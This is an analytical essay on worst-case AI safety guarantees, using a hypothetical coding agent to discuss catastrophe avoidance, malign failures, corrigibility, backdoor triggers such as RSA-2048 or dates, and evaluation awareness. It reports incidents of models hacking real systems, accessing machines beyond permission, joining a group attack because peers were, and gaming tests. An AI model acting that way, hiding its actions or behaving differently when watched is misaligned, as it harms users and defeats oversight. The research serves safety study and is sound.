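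*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) proposes a rule for choosing among research programs to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Worley expects attempts to align such a system to end in total success or catastrophe, with little in between. He concludes that, all else equal, it is better to ignore a research program that would have worked than to pursue one that will unexpectedly fail, and that people should choose their assumptions accordingly. The rule is sensible if it leaves other programs to choose from. If it eliminates every program and other developers build AGI anyway, then ignoring a program that would have worked is as bad as pursuing one that fails.

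### Working where effort makes the most difference

A researcher may also concentrate on bad futures because effort matters most there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success depends on the gap between how much progress people make, a, and how hard the problem is, h, through a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−h)).

The slope of this curve is p(1−p), which is 0.25 when success and catastrophe are equally likely but 0.0099 when the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 99%. A small amount of progress is therefore about 25 times as valuable at even odds as at either of those extremes.

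Suppose a researcher thinks alignment is 90% likely to be easy and 10% likely to be hard, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1% if it is easy and 50% if it is hard. Her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then about 6%. A unit of progress that helps only in the easy case is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.009, while one that helps only in the hard case is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025. She should therefore work on the hard case, even though she considers it nine times less likely. With these numbers, the easy case becomes the better choice only if her probability for the hard case drops below about 4%.

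By the same reasoning, pessimists should focus on futures that are better than they expect. Shlegeris finds this reasoning in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, another dialogue by Yudkowsky, in which the security expert thinks a careless project is so unlikely to succeed that small improvements to its security aren't worth her time. The scenario a researcher chooses to work on is therefore a poor indication of what she expects to happen.

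The calculation treats a unit of progress as equally easy to achieve in every case, and it ignores what other people are doing. If hundreds of researchers already work on the evenly balanced case and nobody works on the others, the next researcher may do more good on one of the others. Information about which cases people are working on and how well that work is going would change the conclusion more readily than a small revision of the forecast.

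A large drop in someone's estimate of the risk should still affect how much they prioritize it. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default, but people kept telling him to work on it because of the remaining 1% chance that it wouldn't be. The essay's answer is that 1% of something huge is still huge, but that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important.

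### Many unlikely failures

Some plans fail if any one of many unlikely things happens. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI system's training data and corrupts the labels. He doesn't think this is very likely to cause a disaster, but he suspects there are a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. He thinks some people should try to eliminate them one by one, an approach he calls "Murphyjitsu".

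It fits both of Phuong's questions. If each of a hundred independent scenarios has a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 63%, so trouble is more likely than not. If each has a 0.1% chance, the total is under 10%. To choose between these totals, we would need to estimate how many scenarios there are, how likely a typical one is, and how many share a cause. Arguing about whether the terrorist is realistic won't settle that. Shared causes also affect how much work prevention takes, since a check for corrupted labels would catch corruption by a disgruntled employee or a software bug as well as by a terrorist. Removing scenarios one at a time is slow. At 1% each, eliminating ten of the hundred lowers the total only from 63% to 60%.

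One reviewer later called the post "relatively banal" and complained that the list had no clear thread. The reviewer also thought that Shlegeris had barely explained the logistic argument, had tacked on the point about optimism, and had listed replies to skeptics where he should have explained how the arguments differ. Another reviewer wrote that the post had revealed a confusion they hadn't known they had, and had given them a good framework for thinking about it. The complaint about structure is fair, and the post would have been better if it had opened with Phuong's questions, which come only in the last lines. But the replies are more useful than the first reviewer acknowledges, because they identify what a skeptic would have to show in each case.

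### Mistaking a requirement for a forecast, and the reverse

Suppose the company's engineer requires the coding agent to protect a hospital's records even if an attacker has planted instructions in every file it reads. A manager who hears this as a prediction of disaster may drop the requirement as alarmist because a log records only three attempted attacks in the past year. The log is good evidence about how often attacks happen, but not about what the agent does during one, and a single successful attack could destroy the records.

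The opposite mistake is to treat a low forecast as evidence that a system is robust. A 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe could mean that an attack has a 0.1% chance of happening and the agent always fails when attacked, or that an attack is certain and the agent has a 0.1% chance of failing. The agent is robust only in the second case. If the company then sells the first agent to a bank that criminals attack every week, the 0.1% forecast no longer applies.

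A worst-case guarantee supports a low forecast of risk for the failures and situations it covers. The guarantee does not follow from a low forecast, though, since the forecast can be low simply because customers are honest, there are few users, or a person approves every action, and the company can change any of these without changing the model.

### Another meaning of "worst-case AI safety"

Some researchers, including Tobias Baumann in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, use "worst-case AI safety" to mean work on preventing the worst possible outcomes, especially suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann wants to keep advanced AI systems from creating vast suffering as a means to some other goal, and to keep conflicts among them, or between them and people, from escalating to terrible results. The second aim includes removing other agents' reasons to threaten an AI system and keeping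 the system from making or carrying out threats itself.

"Worst" here refers to how bad an outcome is, whereas a worst-case guarantee concerns the situation in which a system performs worst. A guarantee that the coding agent never deletes a file without permission can be worst-case even though it has nothing to do with suffering. Someone could also try to prevent vast suffering with an average-case standard, by bounding its probability over the situations they expect.

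Baumann doesn't think alignment is enough for this purpose, since an AI system under human control could also cause great suffering. He suspects that preventing particular outcomes is easier than aligning a system with human values as a whole, but concedes that the main difficulty may be getting any reliable guarantee about advanced AI. One reader objected that the same technical methods might serve both aims, as one sorting algorithm can sort numbers or words. The counterargument was that developers will in practice use such methods to make AI pursue human values or economic goals, and won't necessarily add precautions against suffering.

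## Choosing which failures the guarantee must exclude

A worst-case demand is plausible only for failures that an AI system can avoid in every situation the guarantee covers. Nobody working on worst-case guarantees asks for a system that never makes a mistake, because some mistakes are unavoidable. For example, two customers may send the coding agent the same project with the same request to tidy it up, one wanting shorter functions and the other wanting fewer. The agent sees identical inputs, so it can't be sure of pleasing both. But it can always avoid wiping their databases, because it can leave a database alone whatever the customer meant.

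Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a formal case for a narrower guarantee. In his slides *Alignment UKAISI 2025* (2025), he concludes that aligning an AI system to all human values will not work, but that aligning it to a small set of values in a strict order of priority can avoid the problem.

### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano made the narrower demand precise in *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), an essay first published in 2016. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

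In his model, an agent works through a series of episodes, each producing a reward r between 0 and 1 and a transcript τ of everything the agent observed and did. During training, the developer can show any transcript, even an invented one, to an oracle that decides whether it is catastrophic. The oracle might be a quality-assurance analyst. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the learner has failed.

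Reinforcement learning usually aims for as much reward as the best policy in some class C, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Christiano compares the learner only with the policies in C that never make a catastrophic decision. If C_safe is the set of those policies, the aim is

Pr[τ is catastrophic] ≈ 0 and E[r] ≈ the highest E[r] of any policy in C_safe.

Suppose a reckless coding agent could finish 95% of its tasks, while the best policy that never endangers a database finishes 93%. The learner then has to reach only 93%.

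With unlimited access to the oracle, a developer could achieve this by brute force. Before each episode, the developer runs the agent in every possible environment. Whenever the oracle flags a transcript, the developer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. For a competent learner, the number of corrections is at most the time it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. But this search is impractical. Even if each environment consisted of just 100 yes-or-no observations, there would be about 10³⁰ of them, and trying a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Christiano proposes training an adversary to find catastrophic transcripts instead, though he doesn't think this can work on its own.

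The essay also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever nature does. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that no such policy exists if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes. For example, a fire can destroy a customer's server while the agent is correcting a typo. The essay avoids this problem by counting a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that people have a right to expect it to handle. Shah's complaint was that the essay should have acknowledged that the training therefore targets only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen.

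That limit is useful because, as another commenter noted, an agent ordered never to let a catastrophe happen would spend much of its effort predicting disasters and preparing for them. The coding agent might refuse to correct the typo until it had backed up the server in other cities.

### What makes a requirement worth imposing

Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) proposes a training method built on two conditions for "acceptable" behavior, which he takes from Christiano. People can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behavior at all times doesn't make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. Hubinger's candidates for what to require include corrigibility (accepting correction), not deceiving people, and myopia,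 which roughly means optimizing only for the immediate results of an action.

It's hard for a developer to forbid enough to rule out terrible behavior without forbidding so much that the model can't do its job. Adding a penalty for unacceptable behavior to the ordinary training loss doesn't solve the problem because, as Hubinger notes, this gives only an average-case guarantee of acceptability, and only without distribution shift.

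One reader doubted that acceptable behavior and a high average reward are enough, and wrote the combination as

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)),

where π is the policy, o an observation and a the action the policy chooses. The function f measures performance, c measures how catastrophic the behavior is, and the maximum is over all observations. The formula averages decisions as if each mattered separately and then subtracts the worst one, so it misses how decisions combine. A wrong character can stop a program from running, but a second wrong character in the same program does no further damage. Several copies of an agent that have to meet may each choose a sensible place and still fail to find one another.

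Christiano replied that he had never meant catastrophe avoidance to fix this. He meant it to keep a few decisions from mattering enormously more than the rest, and he leaves the overseer, the person or system that scores the agent, to account for how decisions interact. His reply is consistent, but it gives the overseer a very difficult job.

A more serious objection in the same discussion was that avoiding catastrophe may not be separable from the rest of the task. If people use an AI system to help prevent a nuclear war, its ordinary reasoning about the war is also its reasoning about the catastrophe. Dividing the work into small decisions helps if errors are independent, but a flaw in the system's understanding would cause many errors at once. A guarantee that excludes a short list of failures is therefore better suited to a coding agent than to an adviser on nuclear strategy.

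Christiano argues that a wide safety margin can keep the requirement from making the task much harder. The coding agent could treat every permanent deletion outside its working folder as forbidden, even though most would be harmless, so that it doesn't have to learn exactly which deletions are dangerous. An image classifier has no such margin when it must label every altered picture correctly. Christiano measures the difficulty by how much larger a model has to be to meet the requirement on every input while still doing its task well.

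### Malign and benign failures

In 2018 Christiano narrowed the demand further by dividing failures into benign and malign ones. In a benign failure, a system doesn't know how to handle a novel situation and behaves erratically or in a way that serves an outside attacker. For example, the coding agent might misread an odd folder layout and delete the wrong folder. In a malign failure, the system goes on acting competently, but towards a goal nobody intended. The agent might delete a log to hide from the company that it has given itself new permissions. Christiano thinks that eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, but that eliminating malign ones might be possible.

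His main reason is that a malign failure needs the model's competence, which comes from training. Gradient descent improves a model only through its behavior on the training data. A part of the model that does nothing on those data isn't improved, so it can't contain a skillful plan for deceiving the company. Any malign failure must therefore use parts of the model that were active during training, but under conditions that differ from training. Developers can study those parts during training without anticipating every situation the model will meet later.

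Shah took this argument to assume that AI systems won't generalize well beyond their training data, and he wasn't confident of that. Christiano answered that he wasn't assuming this. He said a model can act intelligently in a new situation, but the parts that make it intelligent must have done something in training. Shah said the argument was clearer on rereading.

Choosing which failures to exclude narrows the search for malign ones but doesn't show that the search will succeed. In training, a coding agent deletes files, edits logs and requests permissions for good reasons. A model that fails malignly could use the same skills and add only a rule for when to misuse them, which might be a tiny part of the model. Christiano suspects that the model would also have to check this rule during training, which would give researchers something to find. But they can't safely set up a real opportunity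 for disaster to see what the model does. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on controlling what AI systems aim for, describes this as a problem of "generalization without room for mistakes".

Malign failures are also less likely to happen by accident. Suppose that secretly taking over a customer's account requires 20 correct steps and a confused agent has an even chance of getting each one right. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts, whereas it can delete a database with a single command.

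A guarantee against malign failures alone would not be enough for a hospital, because its records are lost whether the agent was scheming or confused. Christiano accepts that benign failures can threaten humanity's survival when stakes are high, as human incompetence can. The defeats of superhuman Go programs suggest that greater capability doesn't necessarily remove benign failures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average performance.

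### Wrong preferences and corrigibility

A small error about what people want can turn into a malign failure. Christiano's example is a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the predicted preferences. The wrong prediction is incompetence, but the search turns it into competent action against the person. If the coding agent overestimates how much a customer values free disk space, it may delete the archives and then block the backup system from restoring them, since that would fill the disk again.

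Christiano hopes that aiming for corrigible behavior, rather than for the best possible outcome, would make the distinction sharper. A corrigible agent with the same wrong estimate of disk space might still remove the archives, but it wouldn't resist if the customer restored them or changed its instructions. Pursuing the right values doesn't provide this protection. Christiano expects that an AI system that effectively optimized an indirect definition of his long-term values would probably disempower him in the short term to expand faster.

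He called the hope that corrigibility would help "highly speculative". He also conceded, in a reply to Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), that nobody had defined the concept precisely or had a training method they believed would ensure it.

Shah at first thought that even a corrigible agent of low ability would know enough to avoid catastrophes, so it might not need explicit training against them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, replied that such training may be necessary to make the agent corrigible. Without it, an agent could look corrigible on the training distribution and do something malign once deployed. Shah agreed. A worst-case guarantee may therefore need to require corrigibility, but corrigibility can't replace the guarantee.

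Dai also questioned Christiano about errors about values. Suppose an AI system fails to infer that its user objects to simulating minds that suffer, and simulates them. Christiano would still say that the system is trying to do what the user wants, because it aims to satisfy the user's wishes, whatever they are, but is mistaken about them. Dai thought that some errors about values must be too severe for that description, and asked for a more formal definition. He also objected that treating such errors as incompetence makes urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AI systems, sound less important. Dai's objection is a good one for someone choosing a forbidden set, because an error can be intolerable even when the system meant well.

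Researchers have since proposed formal definitions of corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. The paper's later version claims to construct a corrigible version of nearly any goal without losing performance. The method uses predictions of the reward the system would get if it could prevent updates without effort. An agent that chooses its actions by those predictions gains nothing by working to prevent updates.

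In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi studies the off-switch game, a simple model in which an AI system can let a person turn it off or stop them from doing so. He gives the agent five separate objectives, including deference, keeping the switch available, and a limited task reward, and ranks them so that no amount of a lower one outweighs a higher one. He proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of the game.

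Both results concern the goal an agent should have. A developer still needs evidence that a trained network has that goal and acts on it for every input. Yudkowsky expects this to be hard, because he thinks deference is an unnatural pattern of thought that a model won't readily learn from human-labelled examples.

### When the oracle misses a catastrophe

A guarantee can fail because its definition of acceptable behavior is too weak, or because the overseer fails to notice that a model violates it. Hubinger treats these failures separately, since a developer would fix the first with a better definition and the second with a better overseer.

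Christiano thinks a person may be a good enough judge of weak AI systems, but a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human. He therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. The team also needs a solution to the informed oversight problem, which is how an overseer can learn enough about why a system chose an action to evaluate that action. He thinks past pessimism about reliability came partly from imagining models much smarter than their overseers. This is a reason for hope only if developers can keep the overseer more competent than the model.

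In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler discussed a system that behaves well in training and then seizes control. He saw this as mainly a high-stakes problem but partly an oversight problem. In his story-writing experiment at Redwood Research, injuries that human readers could recognize stood in for catastrophes.

An oracle's errors also affect what a model learns. A capable model can learn to predict which harmful transcripts the oracle misses, and more training on the same verdicts won't correct that. If one transcript in a million is catastrophic and the oracle wrongly flags one in a thousand, the training data will contain about a thousand false alarms for every real catastrophe, and the model may become safe only by avoiding much useful work.

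### Three forbidden sets for the coding agent

Suppose the company considers three rules. The broad rule is that no customer ever suffers a loss while using the agent. The narrow rule is that the agent never runs a recursive delete command, which removes a folder and everything in it, on a live folder.

Under a workable rule, the agent never takes an action that it could have foreseen would permanently remove customer data, unless the account owner has approved the removal on a screen that no file or message can alter. It also never disables backups or logs, or interferes with the company's ability to stop or retrain it.

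| Event | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a slow function that costs a customer money | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A fire destroys a server during a task | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent empties a remote database without approval | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The agent switches off backups | Allowed until it causes a loss | Allowed | Forbidden |
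| The agent recursively deletes a live folder with the owner's approval | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

No agent can satisfy the broad rule, since it covers fires. The narrow rule is easy to satisfy and check, but an agent with an unintended goal could use a different command. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* calls such a workaround the "nearest unblocked strategy".

The agent can always obey the workable rule by doing nothing, and it can usually obey it with little disruption to its work by moving files to a recoverable trash folder. The rule covers confused deletions as well as malign ones, because either could destroy a hospital's records. The ban on interference is aimed mainly at malign failures.

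Code that the agent writes today and the customer runs next month is harder to judge. If the code contains a command that deletes old records on the last day of the year, the agent could have foreseen the loss, so the rule forbids it. But an oracle that only monitors the agent's work, or runs the new code once on a copy of the project, will probably miss the command. The company could require a person to review all code that can delete data, which would slow the agent down, or it could tell customers that the guarantee covers only commands the agent runs itself.

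## Choosing which situations the guarantee covers

"Worst case" has a definite meaning only for a specified set of cases. If a company promises that its coding agent will protect customer data in the worst case, the company might mean the worst typing error in a request or the worst file that a skilled attacker could plant. In the worst-case formula, this set is X, and adding a single input to it can make a true guarantee false.

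Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most papers on defending image classifiers had not specified which situations the defense was meant to cover. They wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the model, which inputs the attacker can supply, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

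### Small changes to known inputs

The narrowest set in common use contains slightly altered versions of inputs from the test data. An attacker may change the pixels of a given picture as long as the total change, measured by a simple formula, stays below a limit. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers. Because the rules are precise, researchers can search the set automatically and sometimes prove that it contains no failure.

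Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Many papers described an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars, but such an attacker could knock the sign over instead. Signs also blow down in the wind, so designers have to handle missing ones anyway. The formula for the size of a change is also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a picture by one pixel is hardly visible but usually counts as a large change.

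The critique is about security, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study small changes. For the coding agent, the set of small changes would include a misspelled request or a renamed variable, but not a malicious file that somebody wrote from scratch.

### A stated operating domain

A developer can instead list the conditions under which the guarantee holds. The company might cover only work on Python projects, done on copies of the customer's files with no internet connection. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment, but accepts that AI systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The guarantee doesn't apply outside the stated conditions, so customers also need evidence that those conditions hold.

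They did not hold in the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had given its Claude models hacking exercises against fictional targets and told them that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the models did have access, and some broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic found the incidents in July 2026 by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. That is about 0.004% of the runs, but it isn't the failure rate for this situation, because the review covered every run with possible internet access, including those in which the model never came across a real target.

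Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to operational failure and reports no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. One model continued after recognizing that its target was real, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into this comparison, since it wasn't a controlled experiment. But the situations the testers assumed the models would face included no real targets, so a perfect score on them would not have shown what the models would do when they met one.

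### Everything likely to occur in deployment

A company that can't confine its agent may try to guarantee its behavior in the situations likely to arise in use. "Likely" has to describe kinds of situation, because almost every exact combination of request and files occurs only once. The cutoff for "likely" also has to be very low, because at a million tasks a day, a kind of situation that arises in one task in ten million still arises about every ten days.

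In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger avoids a cutoff by weighting situations by their likelihood. For each condition that an input might meet, he multiplies

Pr[the condition holds in deployment] × Pr[the model behaves unacceptably, given that it holds].

Weighting situations by how likely they are to arise in deployment directs effort to those that contribute most to the risk, but it requires a good forecast of how the model will be used. Like any average, the result can hide a rare situation in which the model always fails. The forecast can also go out of date quickly, because a message that no customer would send becomes common once attackers learn that it works.

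### Everything an attacker or the system could bring about

Gilmer and colleagues would begin with attackers who plausibly exist and ask what they can supply. They distinguish five cases.

| What the attacker can supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with unnoticeable changes | No compelling example |
| A given input, visibly changed but with its content intact | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade copyright detection |
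| Anything that looks or sounds genuine to people | An advertisement that secretly gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Anything that contains some required content | Spam, or malware that still has to work |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The coding agent faces attackers of the last two kinds. Someone who publishes a code library can put any text in it, but the library has to be useful enough that customers will install it.

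It also matters whether attackers choose their method before or after the company trains its agent. If they choose before, the company can collect samples of their attacks and train on them. If the agent goes on sale first, attackers can tailor their inputs to it, so the guarantee has to hold against methods that nobody has used yet.

The set should also include whatever the system can bring about itself. Shlegeris imagines an AI system that finds a harmful action that ten reviewers overlook. Such a system could also arrange the circumstances in which they would overlook it. The set excludes coincidences that nobody can arrange, such as a disk fault at the wrong moment, and feats beyond the attacker's means, such as guessing a long random key. It therefore grows as attackers get better tools.

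### Every possible input

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) removed nearly all limits on the attacker. The paper, which Christiano co-wrote, proposed a contest in which a model labels pictures as birds or bicycles and may abstain when unsure. Attackers receive the model and its code and can submit any picture. A single confident mistake breaks the defense, and the first defense to survive 90 days wins a large prize. The rules require correct answers on 80% of a set of ordinary pictures so that models can't abstain every time.

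Brown and colleagues wanted such a broad set because a defense against one attack may not work against another. A model that withstands small changes to every pixel can still fail when somebody rotates the picture slightly. They add that a model that never makes confident mistakes would also be safer against accidents.

Even this contest excludes some inputs, since a picture counts only if all the human judges agree on what it shows. Otherwise an attacker could win with a blurry picture that has no right answer. The coding agent always has a safe response, just as the bird-or-bicycle model can always abstain, so covering every input is a reasonable aim for the agent's rule against deleting data. The guarantee would still not cover faults outside the model, such as a tool that runs a different command from the one the agent wrote.

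### Prompts, histories and states of the world

Each of these sets also depends on what counts as one situation. For a simple chatbot, it may be a single prompt. For the coding agent, it may be the whole history of a task, because what the agent does at each step can depend on everything before it. If each of 100 steps can return any of ten results, a tester can easily try the ten results one at a time, but not all 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories.

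OpenAI described a failure of this kind in July 2026. A model working on a long task found that a computing resource had disappeared. It then logged into its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines, without a good reason. OpenAI judged the incident to be low severity. A test that gives the model a fresh prompt each time would miss this behavior unless it also removed a resource partway through.

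Other situations arise only because AI systems help create them. The coding agent might leave a note in a project on Monday saying that deletions no longer need approval, and another copy of the agent might act on it on Friday. Großmann cites an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a large group of OpenAI's agents. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that it should continue, since the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". Testing one agent at a time would not have produced that situation.

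Großmann also argues that AI systems may gradually change the values by which people judge them. If so, a guarantee that covers long-term effects on the world has to define failure in advance. Otherwise, the system could meet the guarantee by changing what people object to.

### Inputs that testers cannot fake

Testers cannot create some of the situations a model could encounter. Hubinger's example, which he credits to Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two very large primes. No one has published the primes or is known to be able to find them, but a single multiplication is enough to check them. A deceptive model could behave well unless its input contained these primes. Testers couldn't write that input, so no amount of testing would trigger the failure. If someone later published the primes, the model could encounter them in use.

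The trick works with any condition that is easier to recognize than to produce. The date is a simpler candidate, since a model that reads a lot of web text can estimate it from the news. Testers can type a false date, but they can't supply next year's real news. *Sleeper Agents* deliberately trained a date trigger into language models. A model could even choose a condition that may be impossible to satisfy, and then testers couldn't establish that any failure existed.

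Hubinger's main reply is that testers can describe an input without producing it. An overseer with tools for reading the model's internal workings could estimate what the model would do if the primes appeared. The overseer wouldn't have to consider every possible condition, because a condition that the model doesn't represent or can't check won't affect its behavior. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires tools that work even on a deceptive model.

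A guarantee that weights conditions by their likelihood in deployment can ignore triggers that will almost certainly never occur. It must still cover dates, which are certain to arrive, and Hubinger thinks a factorization of RSA-2048, another possible trigger, is fairly likely to appear eventually. Triggers would also be useless if test inputs and real inputs came from exactly the same distribution, since a model could then do no better than misbehave at random. But this requires that the model be unable to detect any difference between them, and there is at least one difference to detect, because real use comes later than testing.

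Researchers have also tried changing what a model believes about its situation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The method needs white-box access, and it might fail against the RSA trigger because a model that checks for two primes needn't have any belief about being tested.

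### Models that recognize tests

If ordinary tests look different from ordinary use, a model could behave differently in each without an exotic trigger. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were tests. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting, if the models answer honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any developer's actual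 traffic.

Models vary widely in how often they mention unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Low rates are only mildly reassuring, since Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always say so when it was aware of being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

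Recognizing a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless, and some evidence suggests that most models have done so. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which compliance rates differed by more than 1% for only five of 25 models when the models had reason to think they were being watched. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behavior changes little when they say they are in a test.

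Results for newer models are less comforting. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports the effect of adding one line to a task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. An AI judge made these ratings from readings of the model's internal states. As cheema points out, the ratings don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

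A model can behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models heeded warnings, in a test and in roughly comparable real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick.

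Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator gave up on assessing a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A more useful check is to run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and measure the difference. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July are a reason to examine whether models mistake real situations for tests, too. For most of each run, the models involved believed that the real systems they were attacking were part of an exercise.

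### The range for the coding agent

The company uses a whole task as its unit, from the customer's first message to the agent's last action, including any files and notes that earlier tasks left behind. The guarantee covers every task that a customer, an outsider, an accident or the agent's own copies could bring about, as long as the approval screen works as designed. This includes tasks with planted instructions in any file and tasks where a server disappears halfway through, and it applies whether or not a task resembles a test.

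The guarantee leaves out an attacker who has taken over the account owner's login, because the agent would receive exactly the approval the real owner would give. It also leaves out hardware faults that alter a command after the agent has issued it. The company has to protect customers from both in other ways, and the guarantee should list them as exceptions.

The range does include tasks in which the company has misinformed the agent. If the company says that a database is a disposable copy and nothing suggests otherwise, the agent can't foresee that emptying it will destroy live records, so it hasn't broken the rule. If new customer orders keep appearing in the database, the agent can foresee the loss and has to stop.

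A task containing the factors of RSA-2048 is also in the range, since anyone could paste them into a file once they were public. The company can't test the agent on that task, but it can keep backups on a system the agent has no permission to access, which protects the data as long as the agent can't get around the restriction.

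## Setting a tolerable failure rate for the scale of use

### From incidents to a rate per task

A company can set a tolerable failure rate by deciding how many incidents it would accept over some period and dividing by the number of tasks in that period:

ε = K / N,

where K is the acceptable expected number of incidents and N is the number of tasks. Suppose the company behind the coding agent accepts one expected case in ten years of unauthorized, permanent loss of customer data. At a million tasks a day the agent performs 3.65 billion tasks in that time, so the rate can be at most about 2.7 in ten billion, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per task.

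If failures are independent, an expected count of one loss over the decade means a 63% chance of at least one. For a 95% chance of none, the company would need a failure rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, roughly a twentieth of the rate that gives one expected loss.

A large chatbot needs a far lower failure rate for the same result. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's more than 700 million weekly users sent it about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. By November 2026, about 100 million paying customers made up 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. If messages grew in proportion, people now send about 4.2 billion a day, or 15 trillion in ten years. For one expected incident in that time, the failure rate must be about 6.5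 × 10⁻¹⁴ per message. This message count may well be too low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

Both calculations also assume that use stays constant for ten years. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about two-thirds between those two dates, or roughly 50% a year. If the coding agent's use grew that fast, it would perform about 41 billion tasks in the decade, and the tolerable failure rate would be one-eleventh as high.

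### Attackers, retries and long tasks

The expected number of incidents in N tasks is Nε only if ε is the failure rate on the tasks people actually send. A worst-case guarantee keeps the expected number at or below Nε whatever people send, while an average over the usual tasks can't guarantee this if people send different ones.

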